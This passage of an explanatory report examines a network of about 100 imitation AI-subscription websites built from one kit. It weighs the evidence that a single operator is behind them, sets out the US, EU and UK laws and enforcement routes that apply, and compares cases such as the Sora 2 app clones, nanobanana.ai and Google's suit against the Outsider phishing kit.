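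The kit's version might also help show whether one operator is behind the sites. If the seller updates the kit often, unrelated people who bought it over a year would have a mix of versions, while one person reusing a single download would have the same version on every site. This test wouldn't work if the seller rarely updates the kit or if all the sites went up within a few weeks.

Different sites had different leftover demo material, which is slight evidence against a single operator. Someone who finished one site and copied it 100 times would probably have copied the same leftovers each time. The differences suggest that someone started each site from a fresh copy of the kit, or that different people did the work. But one operator using several templates could also have produced them, because each template may come with its own sample text.

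### The email addresses

These are presumably the contact addresses on Google's consent screen. The kit can't have supplied them, because developers must choose an address they control.

How much the addresses prove depends on what "closely related" means. It could describe any of these patterns (the addresses are invented):

- **One address on many sites.** This would be almost conclusive about who registered the sites with Google.
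- **A numbered series**, such as studiodev01 and studiodev02 at the same webmail provider. Strangers would rarely produce this by chance.
- **Different names at one private domain.** This points to one company, or to customers of one company.
- **The same word at each site's own domain**, such as "support" followed by the site's address. Thousands of unrelated businesses do this, so it would prove nothing.

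The last pattern can't account for all the addresses, since Markovic reports that several were free webmail. Dasic had presumably seen something more distinctive, but it isn't specified in the sentence that contains the conclusion.

It also doesn't say how many sites had related addresses. The most natural reading is that all of them did, and at two minutes a site, a researcher could check 100 consent screens in under four hours. But Markovic describes the addresses on "the sites Malwarebytes examined", which may be a smaller group. If only 30 sites had related addresses, the evidence for a common owner would cover those 30, and little except the kit would connect the other 70 to them.

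Even a distinctive pattern shows only who set up the Google projects. A freelance developer might use a dozen similar accounts to set up projects for a dozen clients, each running a separate business. Sellers could also have bought ready-made Google accounts in bulk from the same supplier. Dasic's phrase "closely connected group" might loosely describe a developer and regular clients, but hardly strangers who used the same supplier.

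### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how much the answer depends on the addresses. In this example, the odds of a single operator before looking at either clue are 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. Each clue has a *likelihood ratio*, which is its estimated probability if one operator runs the sites divided by its estimated probability if many unrelated operators do. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

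The shared files would be nearly certain whether the sites had one operator or unrelated buyers, so their likelihood ratio is about 1 and they don't favor either explanation. If a single operator would produce the pattern in the addresses half the time and unrelated buyers only 1% of the time, the ratio for the addresses is 50 in favor of a single operator.

```
odds         =  1/9 × 1 × 50  =  50/9
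probability  =  50 / (50 + 9) =  about 85%
```

The 1% matters most here. If the pattern is one that unrelated buyers would often produce, the result falls quickly:

| Chance of the pattern among unrelated buyers | Likelihood ratio | Result from odds of 1 to 9 | Result from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 85% | 98% |
| 10% | 5 | 36% | 83% |
| 25% | 2 | 18% | 67% |

The last column uses a higher starting point for readers who find 10% too low. Each extra site costs about $14, so it isn't far-fetched for one person to run 100 of them. The starting point matters a great deal if the pattern is common but makes little difference if it is distinctive, and it's unclear from the published description which it is.

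How Malwarebytes collected the sites could also affect how strongly their similarities suggest a single operator. If the kit has thousands of customers and the researchers selected the roughly 100 sites because their addresses were similar, some of the similarities could be coincidences. If they found the sites in some other way and only then noticed that the addresses matched, coincidence would be a poor explanation.

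The multiplication also assumes that the clues are independent. Suppose the researchers did find an unusual script on every site, but one hired developer had both added the script and registered the Google projects. Both clues would then have the same cause, and multiplying their ratios would count the same evidence twice.

### How researchers have connected other networks

Researchers usually start with one suspicious site, look for an unusual feature, and search for other sites that have it. A match is weaker evidence of a single operator if unrelated people could share that feature.

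The best-documented recent case started with 60 suspected cryptocurrency scam sites that had the same Google Analytics tag, according to DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026), though a later passage puts the number at about 50. The tag identifies the Google Analytics account that receives a site's visitor statistics. Strangers have no obvious reason to share one deliberately, but anyone who copies a page's code may copy the tag too.

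DomainTools, which researches internet domains, then traced the money using wallet addresses it extracted from about 11 of the sites that were online. The two busiest Bitcoin wallets had received about 1.5 bitcoin between them, all from a single address. DomainTools thinks the operator was circulating money to make the wallets look active. A shared wallet and similar domain registrations led DomainTools to a second group of sites, which brought the total to roughly 250 domains.

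DomainTools concludes that one actor controls both groups. It treats a tiny payment linking the two Bitcoin wallets as definitive proof of a connection, which seems too strong, because anyone can send a small sum to any Bitcoin address. The wallets also had a common source of funds, and money from both ended up at the same address, which is better evidence. A copied template wouldn't explain a shared wallet well, because a scammer who left a stranger's wallet on the page would be sending the victims' payments to that stranger.

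Silent Push's *GhostVendors Exposed* gives the largest count, more than 4,000 domains with fake shops. In May 2025, the company's analysts followed up a tip about a Facebook advertisement for an implausibly cheap tool chest. They searched Google for other web addresses containing the product's long name and got fewer than ten results. Six were suspicious shops, but two appeared to be legitimate marketplaces, so the name alone couldn't identify a scammer.

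Silent Push got from there to 4,000 domains by using clues in the sites' content and a "technical fingerprint" that it doesn't describe. Keeping such a fingerprint secret makes it harder for scammers to remove, but outsiders can't tell whether it belongs to one owner or to shop software that many scammers use. The advertising gives a firmer link, though for far fewer sites. One Facebook advertiser, Rabx-B, ran 22 advertisements for a total of three domains, and links to two of the domains redirected to the third.

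In March 2026, Axios reported that DoubleVerify, an ad-fraud detection company, had attributed more than 200 AI-written websites to a single group. The operators had left their AI prompts in the sites' code, including requests for "ultra-literal" headlines and for photos that looked as if a real person had casually taken them on a smartphone. Unrelated operators are unlikely to write the same detailed prompts independently, but they could buy or copy them. Axios doesn't explain how DoubleVerify ruled this out.

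A shared postal address can also help link sites to one operator. Bitdefender's *Active Subscription Scam Campaigns Flooding the Internet* describes hundreds of sites, most of which gave the same contact address in Limassol, Cyprus. An ordinary website kit would not come with that address. Most of the sites in the September case gave no business address, so the researchers had less evidence to use.

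| Clue | Where researchers found it | How unrelated owners could share it |
|---|---|---|
| Identical files | More than 100 subscription sites (Dasic) | By buying the same kit |
| Related developer addresses | The same network, number of sites unclear (Dasic) | By hiring the same developer or buying accounts from the same supplier |
| AI prompts in the code | More than 200 sites (Axios) | By buying or copying a kit that includes the prompts |
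| Analytics tag | 50 to 60 domains, later part of about 250 (DomainTools) | By copying a page or using a kit with the tag still in it |
| Shared wallet | Links between two groups of scam sites (DomainTools) | By using the same payment handler |
| Product pages and an undisclosed fingerprint | More than 4,000 domains (Silent Push) | By copying the pages; unknown for the fingerprint |
| Facebook advertiser | Three domains (Silent Push) | By hiring the same advertising agency |
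| Contact address | Most of several hundred sites (Bitdefender) | By using the same address service |

A kit could explain matching files, prompts, tags and product pages, but not matching developer addresses, wallets or advertisers, and normally not a matching contact address. Malwarebytes does have a clue that a kit wouldn't normally explain, but its case would be stronger if it had also traced payments.

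### Records that would settle the question

**Payment accounts** would be the most useful, because they show who gets the money. A site that takes cards needs an account with a payment company, which normally has to identify the merchant. That company could see whether 100 checkouts pay into one bank account. PayPal presumably knew the name of the merchant on the fake Malwarebytes site, even though buyers couldn't see it. In its case, DomainTools also recommends looking for the identity records that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance holds for one account.

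Even if the sites share one payment account, more than one seller could be behind them. ScamWatchHQ, a scam-warning site, describes fake-shop networks that work like franchises. A core team provides the servers, templates and payment processing, and separate operators run the individual shops. In a network like that, the takings would go into one account and then be shared among many people, so investigators would also need to see where the money went next.

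**Domain registrations** show who rented each web address. The public record often omits the owner's name, but the registrar has billing details. The public registration dates can also help, since 100 domains registered in a few batches through one registrar would suggest a single buyer. But the dates can mislead, because many of the domains in DoubleVerify's network had hosted legitimate sites whose owners let the registration lapse. One had belonged to a financial blogger who died.

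**Google Cloud project ownership** would show who set up each sign-in. Google knows which accounts manage each project, and it can probably tell whether supposedly separate accounts share a recovery phone number or log in from the same place. Outsiders can often check whether two sites use the same project, because the client ID in a site's login request usually begins with the project's number. Two sites with the same number almost certainly have the same developer, but different numbers would prove little, because one person can create many projects.

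The kit's seller may have a list of customers. If it shows a hundred separate purchases, that would be strong evidence that the sites had more than one operator. A single purchase would suggest one operator, unless the buyer had passed the files on.

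## Are the sites illegal, and who can act against them?

An imitation site that takes money is almost certainly illegal in the United States, the EU and the UK, even if its buyers get a working product. A site with an unfamiliar brand is harder to judge, because selling under an unknown name is legal and the site's legality depends on whether its advertised claims are true. Enforcement is the bigger problem, because most of the sites don't identify anyone to sue.

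The law treats these three cases differently:

- **An empty imitation** uses the name of an existing product, takes payment and delivers nothing.
- **An imitation reseller** also uses the name, but buys access to the real product, for instance through OpenAI's API, and passes it on.
- **An unfamiliar brand** sells under its own name and makes claims that outsiders can't check, such as Astra AI's 12 million students.

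The published evidence doesn't show which case most of the sites fall under. Neither Dasic nor Markovic mentions a lawsuit or official action against any of them, so what follows applies the general rules to the conduct they describe.

### Deception under US law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in business. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their decision. The FTC doesn't have to prove the seller meant to deceive anyone.

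An imitation reseller misleads buyers only about the seller, while an empty imitation also misleads them about the product. Misleading them about the seller is enough to break the law, because people plausibly care whether OpenAI or a stranger is taking their money and handling their files. The markup isn't the problem, since many companies build on OpenAI's API and charge more than it costs them. A reseller could probably stay within the law by stating prominently that it is independent of OpenAI, but a line in the footer wouldn't be enough if the rest of the page suggested otherwise.

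For an unfamiliar brand, the main question is what evidence the seller has for its claims. The FTC expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they publish it. It could therefore win a case over Astra AI's claim of 12 million students by showing that the seller had no good reason to believe the figure, without establishing the true number. If the seller does have records of 12 million students, the claim is lawful, however unlikely it looks.

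In 2025, the FTC brought a case against Workado, which had advertised its AI product as 98% accurate at detecting AI-written text. According to the FTC, independent tests found it was only 53% accurate on general text. Workado had to stop making claims it couldn't support, keep evidence for future claims, and notify customers, but it paid no fine.

Limits on the FTC's powers help explain that outcome. Section 5 doesn't provide for fines on a first offence, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC couldn't use its usual route to court to get money back for consumers. To get refunds directly from a court, the agency generally has to show that a company broke one of its specific rules or certain other statutes, which is the main reason the next few laws matter.

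### The impersonation and review rules

The FTC's impersonation rule, in effect since April 2024, bans falsely posing as a business or falsely claiming its affiliation or endorsement. Both kinds of imitation site would break the rule if their pages led people to think the sites came from the real company. Delivering real access to the model is no defence, because the rule concerns who the seller claims to be.

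The ban on false endorsements could also apply to some sites with unfamiliar brands. One site listed well-known companies as customers. If that list was false and implied that the companies endorsed the service, the site may have broken the impersonation rule without copying anyone's product.

The rule may not cover the site using Omegle's name, because it defines a business as an entity that provides goods or services, and Omegle stopped doing so in 2023. The FTC could still use section 5 against the site if it falsely suggested that the old service had returned.

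A second rule, in force since October 2024, covers reviews and testimonials. It bans testimonials from people who don't exist or never used the product, and a business can be liable for publishing one if it should have known that it was fake. The kit's leftover testimonials fit this rule well, because even if an operator left the sample text up by accident, anyone who read the page would have seen that it praised a different product. The rule doesn't cover an invented number of users, which the FTC would have to challenge under section 5.

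Knowingly breaking either rule can cost up to $53,088 per violation, the amount set in January 2025. If a court treated just seven sales of the $249 plan as separate violations, the maximum penalty would be about $372,000. (Courts have a lot of discretion over how to count violations and how much to impose.)

### Subscription law and "click to cancel"

The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA) covers online plans that keep charging until the customer cancels. It requires sellers to clearly disclose the important terms before taking payment details, get the buyer's informed consent to the charge, and provide a simple way to stop further charges.

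ROSCA applies to all three cases if the plans renew automatically, as monthly plans usually do. An honest reseller with a clear checkout page and a cancel button would comply. An empty imitation might break the act even with a working cancel button, because the FTC argues that the important terms a seller must disclose include what the product does. It took that position in 2021 against MoviePass, which sold a film-a-day cinema subscription and then obstructed the customers who used it most. The case settled, so no court ruled on the argument.

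The best-known recent ROSCA case, against Amazon, is much larger. The FTC accused the company of signing people up for Prime without proper consent and making it hard to cancel. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, made up of a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, without admitting wrongdoing.

The newer Wisey case is more like that of the September sites, although in Wisey the FTC could name the defendants. In 2026 the FTC sued several companies and individuals under the FTC Act and ROSCA. It asked the court to freeze their assets before they knew about the case, because speed and secrecy matter more than the size of the penalty when a seller could empty its bank account overnight. The court issued a modified restraining order on 4 June.

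A stricter rule, known as "click to cancel", would have required sellers to make cancelling as easy as signing up. The FTC adopted it in 2024, but a federal appeals court struck it down on procedural grounds in July 2025, six days before it was due to take effect. According to the law firm Covington (2025), the FTC hadn't done the preliminary regulatory analysis required for a rule that will affect the economy by $100 million or more a year.

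The decision brought back the original 1973 rule. That rule covers only "prenotification plans", according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding*. In these plans, typical of old book clubs, the seller announces each shipment and sends it unless the customer declines, so the rule doesn't cover AI subscriptions.

Gibson Dunn's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Eighth Circuit Vacatur* (2026) reports that the FTC restarted the process on 11 March 2026 by asking for public comments, due by 13 April. In May, Jones Day (2026) still described the 2024 rule as not in effect. The rule's absence makes only a limited difference to the September sites. ROSCA "remains good law", according to BCLP's *I’m Not Dead Yet* (2026), and hiding the seller's identity or selling nothing is a more serious legal problem than an awkward cancellation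 page.

### When it becomes a crime

Someone who takes money online for a product they never intend to deliver commits wire fraud under US federal law, which carries a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison. The UK's Fraud Act 2006 covers the same conduct. Prosecutors have to prove intent, so a developer who sold early access to an unfinished quiz generator and then ran out of money would owe refunds but might not have committed a crime.

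The imitation reseller could be prosecuted for fraud in the US even though buyers got what they paid for. The Supreme Court removed most of that defence in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), which held that tricking someone into a transaction with an important lie can be fraud even if the defendant didn't aim to leave the victim poorer. Prosecutors would still need to show that the lie mattered to buyers, and a small reseller with satisfied customers is unlikely to be a priority.

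### The duty to say who is selling

EU law is stricter about anonymous sellers. The E-Commerce Directive requires a commercial website to give its provider's name and geographic address. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive also treats the trader's identity and address as essential information in an offer that states a price, so leaving them out can make the offer misleading by omission.

If the sites that gave no company name or address were targeting EU buyers, they probably broke EU law by that omission alone, whichever of the three cases they fell under. The operator of a site with English text and dollar prices might argue that it wasn't targeting Europe. US federal law has no general requirement to disclose these details, but California requires online sellers to disclose a legal name and street address before taking payment from buyers in the state.

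The same EU directive bans false reviews and deliberately promoting a product in a way that makes people think another manufacturer made it. When the brand is unfamiliar, the directive's most useful provision lets authorities and courts require a trader to back up factual claims. They can treat the claims as false if the trader doesn't provide adequate evidence, so an anonymous seller's failure to respond would count against it.

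The UK has similar rules in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose part on unfair practices took effect in April 2025. The Competition and Markets Authority can decide for itself that a business broke the rules and fine it up to £300,000 or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The act's subscription rules haven't taken effect yet. They were due in spring 2026 and then delayed to spring 2027, but on 10 August the government brought the date forward to January 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Consumer Law Revolution continues* (2026). Anthony Collins' *Consumer rights* gives the date as 1 January. TLT's *DMCC Act subscription contracts regime brought forward by the PM* notes that officials have confirmed that only the timing changed.

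Sellers will then have to give customers certain information before they enter a contract, send reminders before renewals, and respect new cancellation rights. In September, Carson McDowell (2026) noted that the government still had to pass secondary legislation to settle some details, including how customers end a contract. PPC Land adds that buyers will get refund rights during cooling-off periods. The UK has about 155 million active subscriptions, and the rules are aimed mostly at the ordinary companies that sell them. Someone who bought a plan from one of the sites in September 2026 has to rely on the older law.

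| Law | Empty imitation | Imitation reseller | Unfamiliar brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, section 5 | Breach | Breach, unless the page is clear about who is selling | Depends on the evidence for its claims |
| FTC impersonation rule | Breach | Breach, with the same exception | Possible breach if it invents endorsements |
| FTC review rule | Breach if testimonials are fake | Same | Same |
| ROSCA, if plans renew | Probable breach | Depends on disclosure, consent and cancellation | Same |
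| EU and UK duty to give an address | Breach if none is given | Same | Same |
| Criminal fraud | Likely, if intent is proved | Possible | Possible, if the seller knew important claims were false |

### Trademarks

Trademark law protects names that identify a product's source, and the owner can sue when another seller's use of the name is likely to confuse people. An imitation site is close to a textbook example of such use. An imitation reseller may mention "GPT-6 Astra" to describe what it resells, but it can't present itself as OpenAI. Usually nobody has a trademark claim against a site with an unfamiliar brand, unless its name is too close to someone else's.

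One small complication with the imitation GPT-6 Astra site is that the US trademark office refused OpenAI's application to register "GPT" by itself in 2024, because it found that the letters merely describe a type of software. OpenAI would have a better claim to the full name "GPT-6 Astra". Even without a registration, it could rely on public recognition of the name, since the September launch got plenty of attention.

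US courts have already decided a case about an AI product offered under a confusing name. Guy Ravine owned the address open.ai and offered an image generator there under the name "Open AI". OpenAI sued, and Ravine argued that he had thought of the name first. In February 2024, a federal court in California ordered him to stop using the name. An appeals court upheld that order, and OpenAI won the case in July 2025. The outcome suggests that providing an actual AI service would not protect an imitation reseller. The seller of "GPT-6 Astra" probably has a weaker defense than Ravine, who could at least claim that he came up with the name himself.

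The case took about two years from complaint to judgment, against a defendant whose name OpenAI knew.

### Taking away the domain

A trademark owner can get a domain faster under the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy, or UDRP. Anyone who registers a .com address, or one with many other common endings, accepts this policy as part of the contract. An independent panel decides from written submissions, usually within a couple of months, and can do so even if the domain's holder never replies. The complainant must prove all three of these points:

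1. The domain is identical or confusingly similar to a trademark in which the complainant has rights.
2. The holder has no rights or legitimate interests in the domain.
3. The holder registered the domain in bad faith and is using it in bad faith.

If someone registered gpt6astra-pro.example (an invented address) the day after OpenAI's announcement and sold plans there, OpenAI could easily prove the first point once it had shown its rights in the name. Someone selling an empty imitation has no legitimate interest in the name. The holder would also find it hard to deny bad faith, because the timing makes it obvious that they chose the name for its fame.

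Panels often judge resellers by a test from a 2001 decision about Oki Data, a printer maker. A reseller can have a legitimate interest in a domain containing the brand if it really sells the branded goods, sells only those, accurately discloses its relationship with the brand's owner, and doesn't buy up all the related domains. An imitation reseller may pass most of this test, but it fails on disclosure because customers are supposed to think they have found the official site.

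The policy has two large gaps. It covers only the domain name, so it probably couldn't be used against a fake DaVinci Resolve page at an address like best-video-tools.example, whatever name the page displayed. And only a trademark owner can file a complaint under it, so neither Malwarebytes nor a buyer who paid $249 for nothing can do so.

It also costs more to remove a site than to build one. The World Intellectual Property Organization, which handles many of these disputes, charges $1,500 for a single-panelist case covering up to five domains, before lawyers' fees. The operator could launch 107 more sites for the same amount, at the $14 a site estimated earlier. One complaint can cover several domains with the same holder, but OpenAI can't file on behalf of PixAI, so the work of removing a network that uses many companies' names is split among those companies.

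US trademark owners can also use the Anticybersquatting Consumer Protection Act. If they can't find the person who holds a domain, they can sue over the domain itself and have a court transfer it. They can claim between $1,000 and $100,000 per domain from a holder they do find.

### What payment companies, registrars, hosts and kit sellers can do

These companies can act against a site without knowing who runs it. Their contracts usually let them drop customers for misleading conduct, and each company controls a different part of the site's business.

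**Payment companies** can close the operator's merchant account and sometimes hold back funds to cover refunds. Losing the account would hurt the operator more than losing any single web page. Mastercard also keeps a list of merchants whose accounts have been closed for reasons such as fraud, and other payment companies check it before accepting a customer. If all 100 sites used one account, closing it would stop sales on all of them until the operator found another.

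Operators can get around this with false identities, though opening a second payment account is still more work than registering a second domain. Recorded Future's *Market Opportunities and Advanced Strategies Increase the Impact and Resilience* describes criminals who link fake online shops to fraudulent merchant accounts, then persuade victims to approve the payments. internetcases' *Computer Crime* describes a Microsoft lawsuit over a different scheme, whose operators used shell companies and forged government IDs to pass identity checks.

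**Domain registrars** sell web addresses and can suspend them. Since April 2024, their contracts with ICANN, the body that oversees domain names, have required them to act on good evidence of malware, phishing and a few related abuses. An imitation site that sells a worthless subscription may not count as any of these, particularly when the visitor's password goes only to Google. A registrar could therefore treat the complaint as a dispute between buyer and seller and do nothing.

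Some registrars also read court orders narrowly. In a copyright case brought by Aylo, an adult video company, the registrar Porkbun declined to disable domains because the order named only *registries*, which run domain endings such as .com. Aylo had to go back to the judge, who added registrars to the order, as TorrentFreak reports.

**Hosts** can take the pages offline. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires them to provide a way to report illegal content, and a host that ignores a well-supported report risks becoming liable. But the operator still has the files and the domain, so they can put the same site on another host the same day.

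**The seller of the $249 kit** presumably owns the copyright in code that appears on every site. If the operator broke the licence, the seller could send copyright notices to the hosts of all 100 sites, whatever brands they displayed. It would have much weaker grounds for these notices if the licence allowed unlimited sites and did not prohibit misleading content. Selling a legitimate kit to someone who later misuses it is not generally illegal.

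An imitation reseller depends on one more company, the maker of the model. OpenAI could buy a plan on the site, send an unusual question through it, and look for the same text in its own records. That might identify the API account behind the site, and OpenAI could close it. Buyers of a working product may never complain to their banks, so this could be the quickest way to stop a reseller. (Google can likewise suspend a site's login.)

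European consumer authorities can do more than a private complainant. In serious cases where nothing else works, EU law lets them order hosts to remove or restrict a site and order registrars to delete its domain. The UK gives its courts similar powers. These orders are especially useful when the trader is anonymous, because they apply to companies that are easy to find.

### Google's lawsuit against Outsider

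In June 2026 Google sued the people behind Outsider, the phishing kit that generated 700 new pages after a takedown. The case shows what a rich and determined company can do against sellers it can't identify, and the limits it faces.

Outsider's customers paid $88 a week or $200 a month, according to TechCrunch's *Chinese cybercrime operation that used AI* (2026). They got guides to using AI-generated code and more than 290 templates imitating real organisations. The Washington Examiner's *Google sues suspected AI scam network* reports that the templates covered brokerage firms, phone companies, state motor vehicle departments and New York's road toll system. The complaint alleges that customers encouraged one another to have Google's Gemini write the custom code for their sites, according to The Next Web's *Google sues suspected Chinese cybercrime ring that used Gemini*. The customers then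 sent links by text message and collected passwords and card numbers.

Google's *How we're combatting AI scams with security, legislation and more* reports 9,000 fake websites and more than a million fraudulent URLs. A URL is the address of one page, so a single site can have thousands. Some press coverage misreported the million URLs as a million domains, which would have been very expensive for the operators to register.

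The complaint accuses the defendants of racketeering, wire fraud, copyright infringement and false advertising, among other things. It doesn't give their real names because Google doesn't know who they are. US courts let a company sue unknown people and serve the papers electronically. In February 2026 a Manhattan judge accepted electronic service in another Google phishing case, even though an appeals court had required postal service in a dispute over the "Baby Shark" brand (Brush, 2026, *'Baby Shark' Ruling Doesn't Stop Google Anti-Phishing Fight*).

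A New York judge barred Outsider's members from using Gemini and other AI tools for their scams, according to Law360's *Google Gets Judge To Block 'Outsider Enterprise' Phishing*. Anonymous people abroad can ignore such an order, but it is harder for the companies that serve them to do so. For example, in its earlier case against Lighthouse, a similar operation, Google gave domain registrars a temporary order in November 2025. Google's lawyer told the court that two servers and 2,100 of about 2,500 domains had come down, according to Inner City Press (2025). The registrars also handed over 340 email addresses, but Google still hadn't heard from any of the defendants.

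Against Outsider, Google also had help from the FBI, which seized domains and Shopify storefronts. *FBI takes out huge AI-powered phishing service using over a million URLs* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the FBI also seized servers, Telegram bots and money. An ordinary trademark owner can't seize a server. Google concedes in its announcement that "Litigation alone won't end this," and the kit was soon producing pages again even after the seizures.

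Nobody has as strong a reason to pursue the subscription sites as there was to pursue Outsider. The FBI linked Outsider to an estimated $1.9 billion in losses since July 2023, whereas there is no public loss figure for the September network. Outsider also used Google's name, so Google could sue as a victim. The subscription sites used the names of OpenAI, the makers of DaVinci Resolve and several smaller companies. Each company would have to decide whether its one or two imitators justified the cost of a lawyer.

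Operators can also keep spare domains ready. Malwarebytes has reported about 19,000 domains registered to impersonate major retail brands, of which fewer than 3,000 were already hosting phishing pages or fraudulent shops. Some of the rest may never be used, but an operator who loses one site can switch to a spare domain at once, so anyone removing domains one at a time will always be behind.

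## How common is selling AI services under borrowed names?

Sellers began using the names of several prominent AI products within days of their launches in 2025 and 2026, so the imitation GPT-6 Astra site was not unusual. Nobody knows what share of paid AI subscriptions is deceptive, because the published counts mostly cover malware and stolen logins.

New AI products suit these sellers because buyers don't yet know where to get them. Malwarebytes' *Fake ChatGPT download site infects Windows and Mac users with malware* (2026) points out that people who want Photoshop go to Adobe, but someone who has just heard of a new AI tool tends to search for its name and click whatever comes up.

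Often a model has no official website of its own. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra inside ChatGPT, and Google put the image model known as Nano Banana inside Gemini and its other products. That leaves the domain with the model's name plus ".ai" free for a stranger to register. With HappyHorse, Sora 2 and Nano Banana, people wanted something that the real company wasn't yet selling to them, or wasn't selling under that name.

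### HappyHorse, April 2026

In early April 2026, an unknown model called HappyHorse-1.0 topped several rankings of AI video generators, ahead of models from ByteDance and Google. No company had claimed it, and several websites were already using the name. On 10 April, Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, confirmed that the model was its own. The model was still in internal testing and had no official website, according to TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology. The team wrote in its own post that "anything you've seen out there isn't us," as quoted in ForkLog's *Alibaba’s Happy Horse Tops Video Generator Rankings* (2026).

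Neither article describes what the sites sold, so it is unclear whether anyone paid. Any paying customers almost certainly didn't get HappyHorse, because Alibaba hadn't yet opened its API to outside developers. A site could have supplied another video model under that name, and few buyers would have known the difference.

The two articles mention only one action by Alibaba, its public denial. In the days before it, even a careful visitor had no official page or price to compare the sites with, so the borrowed name was as hard to check as an unfamiliar brand.

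### The Sora 2 apps, October 2025

OpenAI released its AI video app, Sora, at the end of September 2025. It worked only on iPhones in the United States and Canada, and users needed an invitation to make videos. On 4 October, *Sora 2 clones start flooding the App Store worldwide* (Mendes, 2025) reported about a dozen apps using the Sora name in Apple's store. One had OpenAI's logo in its icon, and another had reached ninth place in the photo and video chart. All offered in-app purchases, and some had expensive weekly subscriptions.

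Buyers probably got something other than Sora 2. According to BGR's *Beware Of Sora 2 App Clones Out In The Wild*, the apps were unlikely to have given access to OpenAI's model, and one listing mentioned Veo 3, a rival model from Google. Some buyers may therefore have paid for a working video generator that used a different model.

By the next morning, the apps in Mendes' article had either disappeared from the store or gone back to their old names. But Apple's reviewers had originally approved them, and a few similar apps were still on sale on 10 October, including "PetReels — Sora for Pets".

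The best sales figures for any of these cases come from Appfigures, which estimates app downloads and revenue. It estimated that the Sora lookalikes had about 300,000 downloads and more than $160,000 in revenue, according to Storyboard18's *Fake ‘Sora’ apps flood Apple’s App Store despite crackdown* (2025). That is roughly 53 cents a download, so most users presumably paid nothing.

Even these totals overstate what the launch brought in. Many of the apps had existed under other names, some since 2024, and only 80,000 of the downloads came after OpenAI released its app. If revenue had followed downloads exactly, about $43,000 of it would date from after the launch. (People who were hunting for Sora may have been readier to pay than earlier users, in which case the figure would be higher.)

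After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, hundreds of copycats in app stores charged for low-value or unrelated services under its name, according to EMARKETER's *Sora copycats expose a growing App Store scam economy*.

### nanobanana.ai, August 2025 to early 2026

On 12 August 2025, Google put a new image editor on LMArena, a site where the public compares AI models, under the name "Nano Banana". Google didn't say the model was its own, but people quickly guessed. On 14 August, someone registered nanobanana.ai and soon opened an image generator there. Google officially released the model, as Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, on 26 August.

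The fullest account of the site is *Google LLC v. ORIGAI LLC / SHIHAO ZHANG*, a ruling by Forum, a US organisation that handles domain disputes under the UDRP (described in the previous section). The owner claimed to be a recent graduate who was learning to program, and said the site's name came from a puppy called Nano that loved a banana-shaped toy. The owner also said that the site ran on Google's Gemini, and that "Veo" in its code was left over from an earlier site, veom.ai. The September sites had similarly kept some of their kit's demo text.

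Some buyers did get a working service. In *Lost nano banana account, Can't use google ai studio*, a post on Google's developer forum, Jaren_Horsley described buying credits and making images on nanobanana.ai. The site later moved to a new address, where the credits and images were still available. After clearing the browser's history, Jaren_Horsley couldn't find the new address again and asked Google for help, believing it had always run the site. "Kind of feels like I got robbed," Jaren_Horsley wrote. The replies, apparently from Google staff, suggested an age check and then contacting the cloud billing team, without mentioning that the site wasn't Google's.

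Aruco, a French-language site, describes worse experiences, drawing largely on a Reddit discussion. Users there said they had trouble getting refunds and saw charges they considered suspicious, and some suspected that the images came from a weaker model. These accounts are second-hand and hard to check, but Google's complaint also cites a customer who reported losing money through the same owner's use of the Veo name.

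If the owner told the truth about Gemini, nanobanana.ai is the closest documented match to an imitation reseller.

Google's lawyers demanded the domain nanobanana.ai on 11 September 2025. The owner added a disclaimer, Google filed its complaint on 19 September, and a majority of a three-member panel later found for Google. According to Aruco, the site disappeared from the domain between 29 November and 15 December. By early February 2026, according to a domain broker's blog post, *If People Are Talking About It, Where Do They Go?*, the records listed Google as the owner and the domain had no active site.

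Google got the domain, but the business seems to have continued at a different address and kept its customers. A second user on the Google forum found an old account there, with its projects and tokens intact.

Google could easily have lost the nanobanana.ai case. In October 2025 it lost a case over nanobananaai.com, which was registered on the same day. The panelist in that case thought Google hadn't proved that such a new name had become a trademark, according to Domain Name Wire's *Bananas Google stumbles in cybersquatting case against Nano Banana domain* (2025). The nanobanana.ai panel reasoned that a name can now become known extremely quickly, and that the relevant date was that of the complaint, when Nano Banana had been public for 38 days. Other panels have since agreed, according to Domain Name Wire's *Google firms up Nano Banana trademarks for cybersquatting disputes* (2026).

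These rulings should help OpenAI if it ever files a complaint over "GPT-6 Astra", but they don't make anyone file sooner. In Forum's *Google LLC v. zhiyuan luo*, Google won the domain nanobananas.ai in July 2026, only 24 days after it complained. The owner had registered the domain almost eleven months earlier.

### Schemes that use AI names to steal

Other criminals borrow AI names to get at passwords, bank cards or whole computers, and their victims may never buy anything.

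**The fake ChatGPT download site.** In May 2026, Malwarebytes described a copy of OpenAI's download page that served malware to Windows and Mac users. The malware stole saved passwords and browser data. On Macs it also copied cryptocurrency wallets and tried to replace the owner's wallet apps with altered versions. The Mac malware reportedly rents for around $3,000 a month, twelve times the one-off price of the September network's kit. An operator who pays that much presumably expects to steal far more than a subscription fee from each victim.

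In October 2026, researchers at the security company Island described fake advertising tools named after ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other AI products. When a visitor clicked "Connect", the phishing page displayed a drawing of a new browser window with Google's address in the address bar, according to The Hacker News' *Fake ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude Ad Portals Capture Credentials and MFA Codes* (2026). The fake window collected the passwords of people who manage online advertising. A human operator watched each login and chose which security code to ask for next.

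This is probably the campaign described in Fadilpašić's article about fake ads. It differs from consent phishing, which sends people to Google's real page. One of the sites, museads.ai, appeared on 16 September, a little over a week after Meta launched an AI agent called Muse.

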